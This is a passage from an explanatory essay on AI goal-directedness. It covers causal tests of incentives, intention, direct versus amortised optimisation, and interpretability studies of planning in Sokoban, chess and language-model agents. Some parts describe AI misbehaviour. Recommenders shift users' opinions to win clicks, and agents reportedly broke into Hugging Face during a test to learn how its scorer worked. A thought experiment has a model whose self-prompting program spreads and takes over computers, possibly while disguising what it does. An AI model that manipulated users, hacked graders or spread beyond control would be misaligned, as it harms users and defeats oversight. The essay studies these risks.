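The mouse must have an opportunity to learn about each change. A firm that has not heard about its customers' new habits will keep its old prices even if it aims at profit. This complicates the test for trained networks, because developers often stop adjusting the parameters after training. *Discovering Agents* compares these networks with thermostats. If an engineer alters a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold. But if the thermostat's designers had known about the alteration,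 they would have built a different thermostat. The paper therefore counts the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. Similarly, it counts a reinforcement learner's training process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy. A finished network might still adapt to changes it can observe while running, for example if it plans.

To test whether the recommender was aiming to change users' opinions, we can imagine training it again on users who are the same except that nothing they read changes their opinions. If the retrained recommender chooses the same posts, the original was not aiming to change opinions. If it shows fewer angry posts, the original was choosing some angry posts for their effect on opinions.

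This test casts doubt on the proposal to reward predicted clicks. Developers commonly model users from records of past clicks, made by people whose opinions earlier posts had already changed. If posts affected opinions differently, the records and the predictions would also be different, and the recommender would learn to show different posts. *Discovering Agents* concludes that the recommender may be influencing its users in a goal-directed way, even though the diagram contains no path from later opinions to predicted clicks.

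Everitt is an author of both papers, which disagree mostly about how the developers obtain their predictions. *Agent Incentives* required the model to predict what the original user would click on. Developers could, for example, train it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the company offered the post individually. But the diagram looks the same whichever method they use. *Discovering Agents* therefore accepts the path test only if the agent's policy is the only thing that adjusts when a relationship in the diagram changes. Here the rule for predicting clicks also adjusts.

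The paper describes a similar problem with a common kind of reinforcement learner, in which one part predicts rewards and another part acts on the predictions. Paul Christiano pointed out in 2019 that an apparently reasonable diagram of this system implies that the system is not trying to influence its rewards, although it plainly is. The diagram is wrong because it doesn't show that the part that acts is also an agent.

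### Incentives that a learner may not find

An agent may never learn to influence something, even if it could gain by doing so. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if a behaviour would improve the learner's performance, "revealed" if the learner would pick up the behaviour at a rate above chance, given enough capacity and training, and "pursued" if the learner actually engages in it. A recommender that considers only the next click may have no way to discover that changing someone's opinions today brings more clicks next month, in which case the incentive to change them is present but hidden.

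Krueger and colleagues tested whether changing the learning method without changing the objective could reveal a hidden incentive. In one experiment, an agent repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect. Defecting gave it half a point more than cooperating at that step, but a full point less at the next. The researchers set the agent to value only its immediate reward, so it should have defected, and with a simple learning method it did.

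They then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Each agent's learning rule still took no account of the future, but agents that had been cooperating scored higher when compared, so the procedure copied them.

An ordinary method without this extra selection also failed in three runs out of five. The agent usually repeated its previous action, so it tended to be cooperating when it received the benefit of its earlier cooperation. It could therefore learn to rate cooperation about as highly as defection.

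The researchers also simulated a news service in which showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users became more or less loyal depending on how much the top article interested them. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner than ordinary training did, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. At the same level of accuracy, it produced more change than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60% and less when accuracy was below 60%.

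The simulation included some drift by design, so the drift under ordinary training could have been a by-product. The extra drift among the more accurate recommenders is the evidence that selection was exploiting an incentive. The simulation was too simple to show how much real news services change their users, but it showed that the performance measure alone does not determine which incentives a system will act on.

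### Guaranteeing the outcome

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention by supposing that the outcome would happen whatever the agent did, instead of supposing a change in how an action affects the outcome. The agent intended the outcome if some other action would then have been just as good for the agent.

Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the insurance pays £10,000 and Bob values the garage at £2,000, so he gains £8,000. If he were certain to get the £10,000 anyway, he would do better to leave the garage standing, so he intended to get the money. If the car were certain to burn anyway, he would still gain £8,000 by burning the garage, so destroying the car was a side effect, even if he knew it would happen.

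In symbols, an agent following policy π intends an outcome if there is an alternative policy π′ such that

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with the outcome guaranteed]

An agent may have several reasons for acting, none of which would be enough by itself, so the definition allows a set of outcomes to be guaranteed together. No smaller part of the set may be enough, because otherwise Bob could count as intending to destroy the car just because that outcome was included with the money. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome in this sense only if the outcome lies on a path from the agent's decision to its utility, which is also the condition for an instrumental control incentive.

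The definition depends on what the agent believes. For example, a man on his way to murder his uncle accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He wanted his uncle dead and caused the death, but he did not intend to cause it this way.

Since researchers can rarely inspect an AI system's beliefs, Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version. An observer makes the outcome certain and checks whether the system changes its policy. The two versions agree if the system always chooses an optimal policy and changes it only when it has something to gain. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent that had learned to run to the end of the level, it kept running, so it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course.

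Ward and colleagues tried the same thing with the language model GPT-4. They told it to make a user say "banana", and it dropped hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user mentioned a banana first, but not if the user mentioned an apple. In another conversation, they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It first tried to get the user to say "monkey", and moved on to "banana" once the user had, as we would expect if "monkey" was an instrumental goal.

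But the behavioural version can mislead. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had been trying to teach him. But GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Either way, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make the explosive. Any such test of a language model has this problem, because the experimenter usually has to describe the change in words, and the words may affect the model in other ways.

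A grid world avoids some of this difficulty because the experimenter can change the layout. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid towards a goal square. The model picked up a key in all 100 attempts when a locked door blocked the way, but in only 17% of attempts when the researchers removed the door. Its tendency to pick up the key therefore depended mostly on the key being useful.

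The remaining 17% is harder to explain. Without the door, three-quarters of the model's inefficient moves took it towards the key. In another layout, two equally short routes led to the goal and one of them had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key 67% of the time, and it reached the goal slightly less often than it did without the key there (71% against 76%). It may have learned to associate keys with progress. Collecting a useless one would then be a habit, rather than a means to the goal or a by-product of reaching it.

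*Instrumental Choices* (2026) applies the same approach to tasks that resemble ordinary office work. It varies how useful a suspect behaviour would be, along with conditions such as whether anyone is monitoring the agent and whether it can complete the task honestly. If an agent misbehaves only when doing so helps with the task, that is evidence that the misbehaviour is instrumental. The paper notes that evidence from particular tasks would not show that agents with very different final goals tend to adopt the same instrumental goals.

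Investigators may have to make a similar judgement after a real incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded the next month that the agents seemed to be aiming mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked.

### Can an effect be dangerous if nothing aims at it?

One objection is that harm does not require an aim. An AI system could gain a lot of power because people keep giving it more to do. If a trading program makes money, more firms will use it, until a fault in the program could bring down a market. The program could gain this influence without seeking it, and neither the path test nor the adaptation test would necessarily show that it had sought it.

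The essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* makes the more radical argument that being very good at general tasks is dangerous in itself. Its example is a hypothetical language model with no memory between uses, no wants, and no training in carrying out long plans. A user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model tells him to buy them online. When he asks for a better way, it replies with a short program that would prompt the model for ideas, prompt it again for code to carry out each idea, and then run the code.

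The model had learned to give good answers, and it offered this program because a program that tries many ideas is a good answer, not because it wanted to become an agent. In the essay's speculative continuation, the user runs the program, and its copies begin to improve one another and take over the local computers. If he instead forbids the model to call itself, it can recommend calling another model. If he asks only for advice about factories, it may help him invent machinery that is dangerous in other ways. The essay concludes that strong optimisation makes dangerous options available whether or not the system that finds them has any goals.

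The story is a thought experiment, and it assumes a model capable enough to write code that keeps working as it spreads. But it shows how a safety analysis could go wrong. Developers might apply the adaptation test to the model alone and find that it is not aiming at anything in the world. The program it writes could still pass the test once running, because it would try other ways of getting paperclips if the first ones failed. The developers therefore need to examine the whole system, including any code that people run on the model's advice.

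The essay also suggests a partial reply. It admits that it is easier to avoid optimising the wrong things when no agent is involved, and in its main version of the story, the user reads the program and decides not to run it, which is enough to stop it. A model that was trying to get its program running might have disguised what the program did, or kept suggesting it in different forms.

The trading program could do as much damage as one seeking power, and some of that damage might be impossible to undo. But if regulators limit how much of the market it may handle, it has no reason to look for a way round the limit. This is only reassuring if someone notices the danger in time. A user who runs a model's code without reading it has given up the chance to refuse it, and it then makes little difference whether the model was aiming at anything.

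## Does the agent search for good actions or apply learned rules?

Two agents with the same aim can choose their actions in different ways. Suppose two recommenders both harden users' opinions to get clicks. One might predict the effect of every available post and show the best, while the other might have learned in training that angry posts do well and show them without predicting anything.

In Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge discusses this difference between direct and amortised optimisation. In symbols, a direct optimiser chooses its next action as follows:

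a = argmax_a E[U | h, a]

Here h is the history so far, and E[U | h, a] is the utility that the agent expects, under its model of the world, if it takes action a next. For an amortised optimiser, training first fits a policy to a set of solved cases, each consisting of a history hᵢ and a good action aᵢ:

θ* = argmin_θ Σᵢ loss(π_θ(hᵢ), aᵢ)

The loss measures how far the policy's action is from the good one. When the agent has to make a decision, it only applies the result:

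a = π_θ*(h)

The utility function U does not appear in that last line. In *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, Amos (2022) calls a model "fully amortised" if it maps a situation to a solution without access to the objective. A "semi-amortised" model still uses the objective, usually over several rounds of improvement. Amos also uses "amortised" more broadly than Millidge's definition suggests, since it covers models that developers train without any solved cases, by scoring the model's own answers on the objective.

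Amortising can save a lot of time. In one of Amos's examples, a trained network solved a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds. Training the network took a lot of computation, but the amount per problem falls with each use.

A summary of Millidge's essay, *Beren's “Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation”*, treats direct and amortised optimisation as ends of a spectrum, since most sophisticated systems combine them. According to Millidge, people also combine them, planning when a task is new and they have the energy, and relying on habit when it is familiar or they are distracted.

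### A robot and a blocked aisle

Suppose a warehouse robot can move one square north, south, east or west at each step, and has six steps to reach a shelf four squares east and two squares north. There are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible plans, and the fifteen that reach the shelf each have four moves east and two north in some order. A robot that searches exhaustively scores all 4,096 plans and picks one of the fifteen.

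A second robot has learned from past deliveries to go east until it is level with the shelf and then go north. It evaluates this rule once per step, for a total of six times. For a shelf twice as far away, it needs 12 evaluations, while exhaustive search has to compare about 16.8 million plans. Practical planners avoid checking every plan, but the number of possible plans is still the main reason planning takes so much computation.

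If the planning robot breaks ties by going east first, both robots make the same moves on an empty floor. Then someone leaves a pallet three squares east of the start. Three of the fifteen routes cross that square, so the planner takes one of the other twelve. The robot with the learned rule goes east twice and then keeps trying to go east, even though the pallet is in the way.

As with the maze agent and its red doors, the robots could match in every training case because training included no situation where the two policies would choose different moves. The planner's choice also depends on where each move leads, which the learned rule doesn't take into account.

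The planner avoids the pallet only if someone or something has added it to the map. Otherwise, it would drive into the pallet too. If the second robot had a camera and had trained in cluttered aisles, it might have learned to go round obstacles. In a new situation, a planner's success depends on its model and how thoroughly it searches, while a learned rule's success depends on what the situation has in common with the training cases.

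A change of objective also affects the robots differently. If chemicals spill at the shelf and the manager wants both robots to stay as far away as possible, the planner can score the same plans by distance from the shelf, but the other robot needs a new rule.

### Testing planners against learned policies

*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison with simulated agents. One method learned to predict the results of actions and planned with those predictions. Five others learned policies without such a model. In a single fixed maze, every method tested reached the goal every time. In mazes with new layouts, only the planner succeeded reliably, and it did so even after training on just five layouts.

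The researchers also changed the planner's objective by reversing the sign of its cost, so that it moved away from a pursuer instead of towards a goal. The planner needed no retraining, and it escaped more successfully than the one learned policy that could attempt the task.

The planner reached 80% of its goals in a simple two-room world when good training data were plentiful, while the learned policies reached 86% to 100%. When none of the training data showed an agent going through the door between the rooms, the planner succeeded only 34% of the time, but one of the learned policies still succeeded every time. A learned policy can therefore sometimes combine its experience in new ways without planning. Planning also took about 100 times as long. All these tests involved simple navigation, and Sobal and colleagues do not claim that the results would carry over to physical robots.

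Another test changes a reward in one place. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) describes a version with two exits, one worth 4 points and the other worth 2. Once the agent has learned to head for the first exit, the researchers cut that exit's reward to 1 and let the agent experience the change only near that exit. The best policy is now to head for the other exit from almost everywhere. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) counts an agent as adaptive only if it switches exits throughout the environment without first revisiting the areas farther from the change.

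*The LoCA Regret* (2020) ran such a test on MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans with a model it has learned. MuZero adapted much better than a standard model-free agent but still fell well short of ideal behaviour, even though the task was only to drive a simulated car up a hill. So having a model and a planner does not guarantee that an agent will respond to a change as an ideal planner would.

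### Is choosing the highest-valued action a search?

DQN, a model-free agent that learned to play Atari video games, is harder to classify because it compares actions and takes the one with the highest Q-value, its estimate of the total future reward. Other model-free agents choose an action directly from what they observe, without scoring the alternatives.

Millidge counts both kinds as amortised. But Amos describes control as an optimisation problem in which the agent looks for the action with the highest Q-value. On that description, DQN solves the problem directly each time it acts, and only an agent that has learned to output that action is amortised.

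The disagreement is about which function to treat as the objective. Suppose the warehouse robot uses Q-values and is in the square just west of the pallet. Its estimates are 0.9 for east, 0.8 for north and 0.6 for each of the other two directions. It picks the direction with the highest estimate, so it is directly optimising its Q-values. But if those values come from deliveries made before the pallet was there, and the network cannot detect the pallet, east still scores 0.9. The robot will drive into the pallet until further training lowers that estimate.

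For predicting behaviour, it is more useful to treat reward as the objective and call DQN heuristic, because DQN compares its options using a summary of past experience, without working out what each would lead to now. If choosing the highest-scoring option counted as search, the category would be very broad. A comment on *Beren's “Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation”* points out that a language model that always outputs the most probable next word is also choosing a maximum.

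The distinction also explains part of the dispute over whether trained agents aim at reward. Millidge agrees with Turner that amortised agents, which repeat the kinds of behaviour that earned reward in training, do not aim at it. But if an agent scores its plans by the reward it predicts, reward is its objective, and it may choose a plan that has never earned reward.

### Search guided by learned rules

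Systems that plan usually rely on learned rules as well. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, has a policy network that suggests promising moves and a value network that estimates how good a position is. A tree search looks ahead through possible sequences of moves, using the suggestions to decide which moves to explore and the value estimates to avoid playing every line to the end.

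*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that search produces better targets for training the networks, and that better networks improve later searches. AlphaZero searched using an exact simulator of the game's rules. MuZero did not need one because it learned its own abstract model, which did not have to predict what the board or screen would look like.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, measured how much search adds in chess. They tested AlphaZero and a similar program, Leela Chess Zero, with and without search, and reported the results as Elo ratings. A player rated 400 Elo points above its opponent should score about ten times as much as the opponent over a series of games.

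| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | Both networks with tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

The policy network alone plays the move it rates most highly. To choose a move with the value network, a program compares the positions one move ahead, while tree search looks further. The programs play better with each step towards direct optimisation. However, the two networks also had different training targets, so comparing positions may not explain all of the difference between the first two columns. At these ratings, AlphaZero with search would win about 98% of the points against its own policy network.

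Ruoss and colleagues also trained a network to imitate the search of Stockfish, the strongest chess program at the time. They had Stockfish score every legal move in positions from 10 million human games, which took about 24 years of processor time. The resulting network scored each move from the current position alone and played the best. It reached grandmaster level in fast games against people online. It could not have done this by memorising answers, because almost every game soon leads to positions that nobody has played before. In a tournament between programs, it was rated 2299, compared with 2711 for the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data.

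In winning positions, the network played differently from an agent that searches, though its rating does not show this. The training data gave every forced checkmate the same score, however many moves it took, so the network did not learn to prefer quick wins. Because it neither looked ahead nor remembered its previous moves, it could switch from one winning plan to another without completing either. It sometimes drew or even lost from a winning position. The researchers fixed this by letting Stockfish choose the move in such positions.

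Search can be more useful in training than afterwards. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) found that search helped MuZero mostly by producing better training targets and more informative experience. Searching at test time improved performance in new situations only slightly, and only if the model was very accurate. In difficult environments, search needed good learned estimates to guide it, even with a perfect simulator. A planner may need much less guidance in a small maze, which could explain why the maze results seem to conflict with these findings.

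In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) trained a network to do the planning. Their system, RP1, uses a world model that predicts the results of actions in a compressed form instead of as images. RP1 starts with a plan of doing nothing, and the world model predicts where that would lead. Another network estimates how far the predicted outcome is from the goal. The planning network receives the plan, this estimate, and information about how small changes to each action would affect that estimate, and revises the plan. RP1 repeats these steps several times before it acts.

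The planning network has to learn how to improve a plan, because it never receives the situation or the goal directly and so cannot learn which action goes with which situation. In Amos's terms, RP1 is semi-amortised, because it evaluates the objective when making a decision but has learned how to use the result.

In one test, a robot arm had to move a cube to a nearby position. RP1 succeeded 93% of the time, the strongest conventional planner 80%, and an arm that did nothing 56%. RP1 ran its world model 9 times per decision, compared with 9,000 for the conventional planner, and produced a plan 13 times faster. When 50 planners shared a processor, RP1 was 67 times faster.

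Learning to search has disadvantages too. RP1's plans stopped improving noticeably after eight rounds of revision, whereas an exhaustive search continues until it finds the best plan. RP1 also needs retraining for each new world model and goal distance. Sommer and Schilling did not compare it with policies that act without planning, so their results do not show that these tasks require a planner.

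### Which kind of agent is easier to predict?

Millidge expects amortised agents to be much safer than direct optimisers. With enough computing power, a direct optimiser can find a plan unlike anything it has done before. An amortised agent depends on what its network has learned, so it should stay closer to what it has done before. Even with unlimited computing power, it would find the best description of its training data rather than the best solution to its problem, as a direct optimiser would. Millidge therefore advises developers of amortised agents to pay attention to the data as well as the reward.

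Forum replies to the essay *deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization* dispute this. One says developers could use extra computing power to generate more training data. If an agent explored widely enough, the data might include the harmful solutions that a direct optimiser would have found, and removing them all could be as difficult as keeping a search away from them. Another reply questions whether performance on familiar data can show how an agent will behave elsewhere, because nobody can list all the situations it might meet. The agent that followed a misleading bot into penalties supports this doubt, since it was repeating a habit that had always worked in training.

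The warehouse robots are predictable in different respects. We can be fairly sure that the planner will still reach the shelf after someone leaves the pallet, but we can't be sure which of the twelve routes it will take. We can predict every move of the robot that follows the learned rule when the floor is empty. If the aisle is blocked, its behaviour depends on details of its training that may have made no difference before.

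Predicting what a planner will achieve also requires knowing where its model is wrong. RP1's world model sometimes predicted that the cube would stick to the robot arm after a grasp that missed it, and RP1 made plans that relied on this error. More search could not solve the problem, because the model predicted that those plans would succeed. When Sommer and Schilling retrained the model on the failed attempts, the success rate rose from 93% to 95% with one world model and from 85% to 93% with another. This reduced the problem, but they could not say when it would recur.

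### Language models that reason before answering

A language model generates text in small pieces, using a fixed amount of computation for each, and reads what it has already written before continuing. It can therefore use its own text to keep track of a long calculation. Millidge regards prompting a model to reason step by step as a way to elicit a very basic form of direct optimisation. A commenter in the forum thread reports that GPT-4 wrote better code when it first wrote a plan. Newer models such as o3 reason through problems at length before they answer.

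A model can reason at length without searching. A model asked for the fastest train journey between two cities might write out three routes, add up the times and choose the quickest. It would be comparing options against the objective, although it would rely on learned rules to suggest the routes and do the sums. Another model might describe a single route at equal length because the answers in its training data looked like that. Even a written comparison is a search only if it determines the answer, which it would not do if the model had already settled on a route.

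Developers can also build a search around a language model. If they have a reward model, a network that scores answers, they can have the language model write 16 answers and return the one with the highest score, a method called rejection sampling. Or they can use reinforcement learning to train the language model until its first answer usually scores well. The forum thread uses the first method as an example of direct optimisation and the second as an example of amortised optimisation of the same objective. Rejection sampling generates 16 times as much text per question, but if the developers replace the reward model, the choice of answers changes immediately. The trained model would keep writing answers that suited the old reward model until the developers trained it again.

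A network might also run a search internally, without writing anything down. If so, developers who thought they had trained an amortised optimiser would have a mesa-optimiser, and Millidge warns that they might overestimate its safety. He thinks powerful internal search would be difficult in current networks, because each step of output allows only a fixed amount of computation and has no natural way to branch and backtrack. According to one reply, this is overconfident, because nobody knows what structure a direct optimiser needs, and networks that imitate people who plan may be doing something close to search. According to another, networks trained so extensively could have learned habits that only look like planning.

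## What have researchers found inside trained networks that appear to plan?

Researchers have looked for internal search in trained networks by examining their activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes between input and output.

A plan in a network's activations is not enough to show that the network is an optimiser. An optimiser compares options, so it must at some point represent more than one. It also has an objective that someone could change, as the manager changed the warehouse planner's after the chemical spill.

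### Learning to solve box puzzles

Much of the evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained agents on Sokoban using only rewards, with no simulator or planning algorithm. Their most successful network, DRC, has a memory laid out like the board and runs three layers of processing three times before each move. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of new puzzles of ordinary difficulty. Another agent, which had a built-in component for simulating future moves, solved 84%.

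The researchers judged planning by behaviour and looked for its usual benefits, one being that extra computation before acting should improve performance. They made trained agents wait for up to ten steps at the start of harder puzzles, which gave them more computation but no new information. DRC's performance improved by about 5%, while a simpler network with memory did not improve.

This is consistent with planning, but also with a collection of local rules, which might need several rounds of computation to carry information from one side of the board to the other.

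### Reading a plan and changing it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a DRC network by probing. A probe is a small, simple model that researchers train to predict something from a network's activations. One of their probes predicted, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, or "never" if it would not. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter the square. For each possible answer k, the probe computes a score and picks the answer with the highest:

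score_k = w_k · g

Here g is the list of 32 activations for that square, and w_k is a list of weights the probe learned. A probe could compute the plan itself, so the researchers trained other probes on the board instead of the activations, and these did far worse. Across the whole board, the predictions of the probes trained on activations usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the network uses it. Similarly, yellow stains on a woman's fingers predict that she will smoke, but washing them off will not stop her. To find out whether a network uses a plan, researchers need a causal intervention, in which they change the activations and check whether the behaviour changes to match.

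Bush and colleagues made 200 puzzles in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short route or a long one, and it normally took the short one. They then edited the activations by adding the probe's own weights:

g′ = g + w_k

They added the weights for "never" on the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. When they did this in the network's last layer, the agent solved the puzzle by the long route 98.8% of the time. Random weights of similar size did so 27.8% of the time, though the rate varied a lot from one random set to another. In another 200 puzzles, the edits were meant to make the agent push a box along a longer route. They succeeded 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random weights. Editing the first layer worked less well (56.2%, against 31.5% for random weights).

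These puzzles were specially made and fairly simple. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested a DRC network on a standard set of hard puzzles. They measured each probe's predictions by F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and is 100 for a perfect probe.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that changed the agent's action to match |
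|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The activations contained plenty of information about which box came next, but editing that information rarely changed what the agent did. Only edits to the box directions had a strong effect, and many of those failed because the new direction would have trapped the box. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the success rate rose to 82.5%.

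An intervention can also fail because it changes the wrong activations, so a failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found activations that represent the agent's movements directly. Editing these worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% by the same measure for edits based on the earlier probe. The probe had apparently included activations that accompanied the plan but had no part in it.

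In the 2024 experiments, the agent sometimes walked in a circle at the start of a puzzle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. Its plan improved faster during these circles than at other times. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the agent wait six steps before moving, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared, so most of them were apparently a way to gain time for planning.

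### Does the Sokoban network compare routes?

The DRC network might form a single plan and gradually improve it. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) therefore distinguished having a plan from searching, which involves generating several plans, predicting their results and selecting the best. They concluded, with low confidence, that DRC does not search. They found no activations that represented the value of each plan, and the thinking time a puzzle required was unrelated to the number of positions a standard search algorithm had to examine.

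Bush and colleagues had seen signs that the network evaluated routes. In some puzzles, it first represented an obvious route that would not work and then replaced it with a longer one. But these were individual examples, and they did not show how the network rejected the first route.

The 2025 paper, by four of the researchers behind the 2024 study, traced the process in more detail and reached a different conclusion. DRC's memory consists of 96 grids of numbers, each laid out like the board. Many of these grids represent a direction of movement. In a grid for pushing boxes right, for example, a strong signal on a square means that the agent will push a box right from there. The network builds its plan in roughly this way:

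1. It marks possible moves next to each box and each target.
2. It extends these marks into lines, one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. It favours going straight over turning.
3. Where a line runs into a wall, the signal becomes negative. The negative signal spreads back along the line and erases it, so that another route can grow.
4. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one is left.

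Several interventions support this account. Fifty-nine of the grids hold routes, and erasing what they had stored from the previous step reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%. Erasing the same information from the other 37 grids reduced it by only 10.5%. The number of grids erased doesn't fully explain this difference, because erasing a random 37 of the route grids still reduced the share by 41.3%.

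When the researchers changed the negative signals at a wall to positive ones, the network drew a route through the wall. They also removed the connections through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, and in a puzzle with two equally good routes, both stayed active.

So DRC does compare options, at least in the sense that it represents competing routes at the same time and keeps one, but it does not compare them by reward. Training deducts 0.1 points for every step, so a shorter route earns more. Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the network took this into account by giving it two unfinished routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each route had two squares left to fill in, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter.

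The network seems to take whichever route makes a strong connection first. In an ordinary puzzle, that is usually the shorter one, so the network behaves much as it would if it were counting steps.

Each of the four steps is a local rule about a square and its neighbours. This is compatible with planning, because route-finding programs can also work by repeatedly applying a simple rule to neighbouring squares. Together, DRC's rules generate alternatives and eliminate all but one, which a rule that goes directly from a familiar layout to a move does not do.

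Some of the network's behaviour still looks more like habit than planning. Moving the agent or changing an obstacle slightly can change the network's plan for no apparent reason. The researchers also could not explain what determines when it switches from one box to another.

The Sokoban results bear on two earlier doubts about internal search. Hubinger and colleagues wondered whether gradient descent could build a search in small steps. But in DRC, the competition between directions emerged within the first 1% of training, and four separately trained networks developed the same main features. Millidge pointed out that networks do a fixed amount of computation for each output. DRC partly avoids this limit by keeping its unfinished plan in memory from one move to the next. DRC's memory also has the same layout as the board, which suits this method of planning, so other kinds of network may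 not learn anything similar.

### Looking ahead in chess

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero without its tree search.

This network had learned to imitate the results of an earlier version's searches, so it is an amortised optimiser by training. It might have learned to recognise good moves from the current position alone. For example, a knight move that attacks two pieces at once creates a recognisable pattern and is often good. Or the network might have learned to work out what would happen next.

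The researchers chose 22,500 puzzles that Leela could solve but a weaker network could not. In each puzzle, the player makes a move, the opponent replies, and the player follows up. To find where Leela stored the information it used to solve them, the researchers used activation patching, a kind of causal intervention. They ran Leela on each puzzle and on a slightly altered version, for instance with a piece added or removed. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original run. If Leela then gave the right move a much lower probability, that square had stored important information. They chose alterations that changed Leela's answer a lot but the weaker network's only a little, so that simple patterns were less likely to explain the results.

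Patching the square where the follow-up move would land lowered the log odds (the logarithm of the odds) of the right first move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. As a control, the researchers patched 61 other squares one at a time and recorded the largest effect in each puzzle. This maximum averaged only 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%. The researchers left out the altered square and the square where the first move lands, because both would affect the output in any case.

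The network also had an internal link that often carried information from the follow-up move's landing square to the first move's. Removing that link lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, while removing all 4,095 other links in the same component had a much smaller effect. A probe predicted where the follow-up move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of the network with random parameters.

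Pattern recognition alone would not easily explain why the choice of first move depends so heavily on a square that matters two moves later. But the researchers had selected puzzles that were likely to require look-ahead. In 83% of them, the opponent replied by moving to the same square as the first move, often to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other 17%.

Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the network considers several sequences of moves and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, although this varies a lot with the position. This makes comparison more plausible, but a network could represent several sequences without choosing its move based on which turns out best.

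A network may also look ahead and then not act on the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests on puzzles whose solutions the network appears to "forget", and argues that learned priors (expectations about which moves are usually good) can override look-ahead. Local rules and look-ahead may therefore compete within the same network.

Jenner and colleagues point out that the chess network that learned to imitate Stockfish resembles Leela's in design and strength, so it may also have learned to look ahead internally. If so, it relied on more than rules about the current position.

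### Choosing a rhyme in advance

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic researchers examined the internal workings of one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, including how it writes rhyming couplets. According to Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, they found that Claude was already representing words that rhyme with "grab it" at the break between the lines, and that it wrote the second line to end with "rabbit". The model could instead have written the second line and looked for a rhyme only when it reached the end.

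Other models do not necessarily work this way. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested models of more than ten sizes from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In all three families, probes could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, and did so more accurately in larger models. But patching those activations showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on them.

In Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme word in the first line drove the choice of rhyme up to about the 30th layer, after which the activations at the line break did. Five attention heads, components that move information between parts of the text, accounted for about 90% of this transfer. In all the other models, patching the line break had almost no effect, and the first line's rhyme word remained the main influence throughout the second line. These models can produce a rhyme by using that word when the rhyme is due,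 without having chosen the rhyme in advance.

This is the most informative of the 2026 findings because Ma and Rui ran the same two tests on many models, and the two tests gave opposite results in most of them. If they had used only probes, they could have concluded that all three families plan their rhymes.

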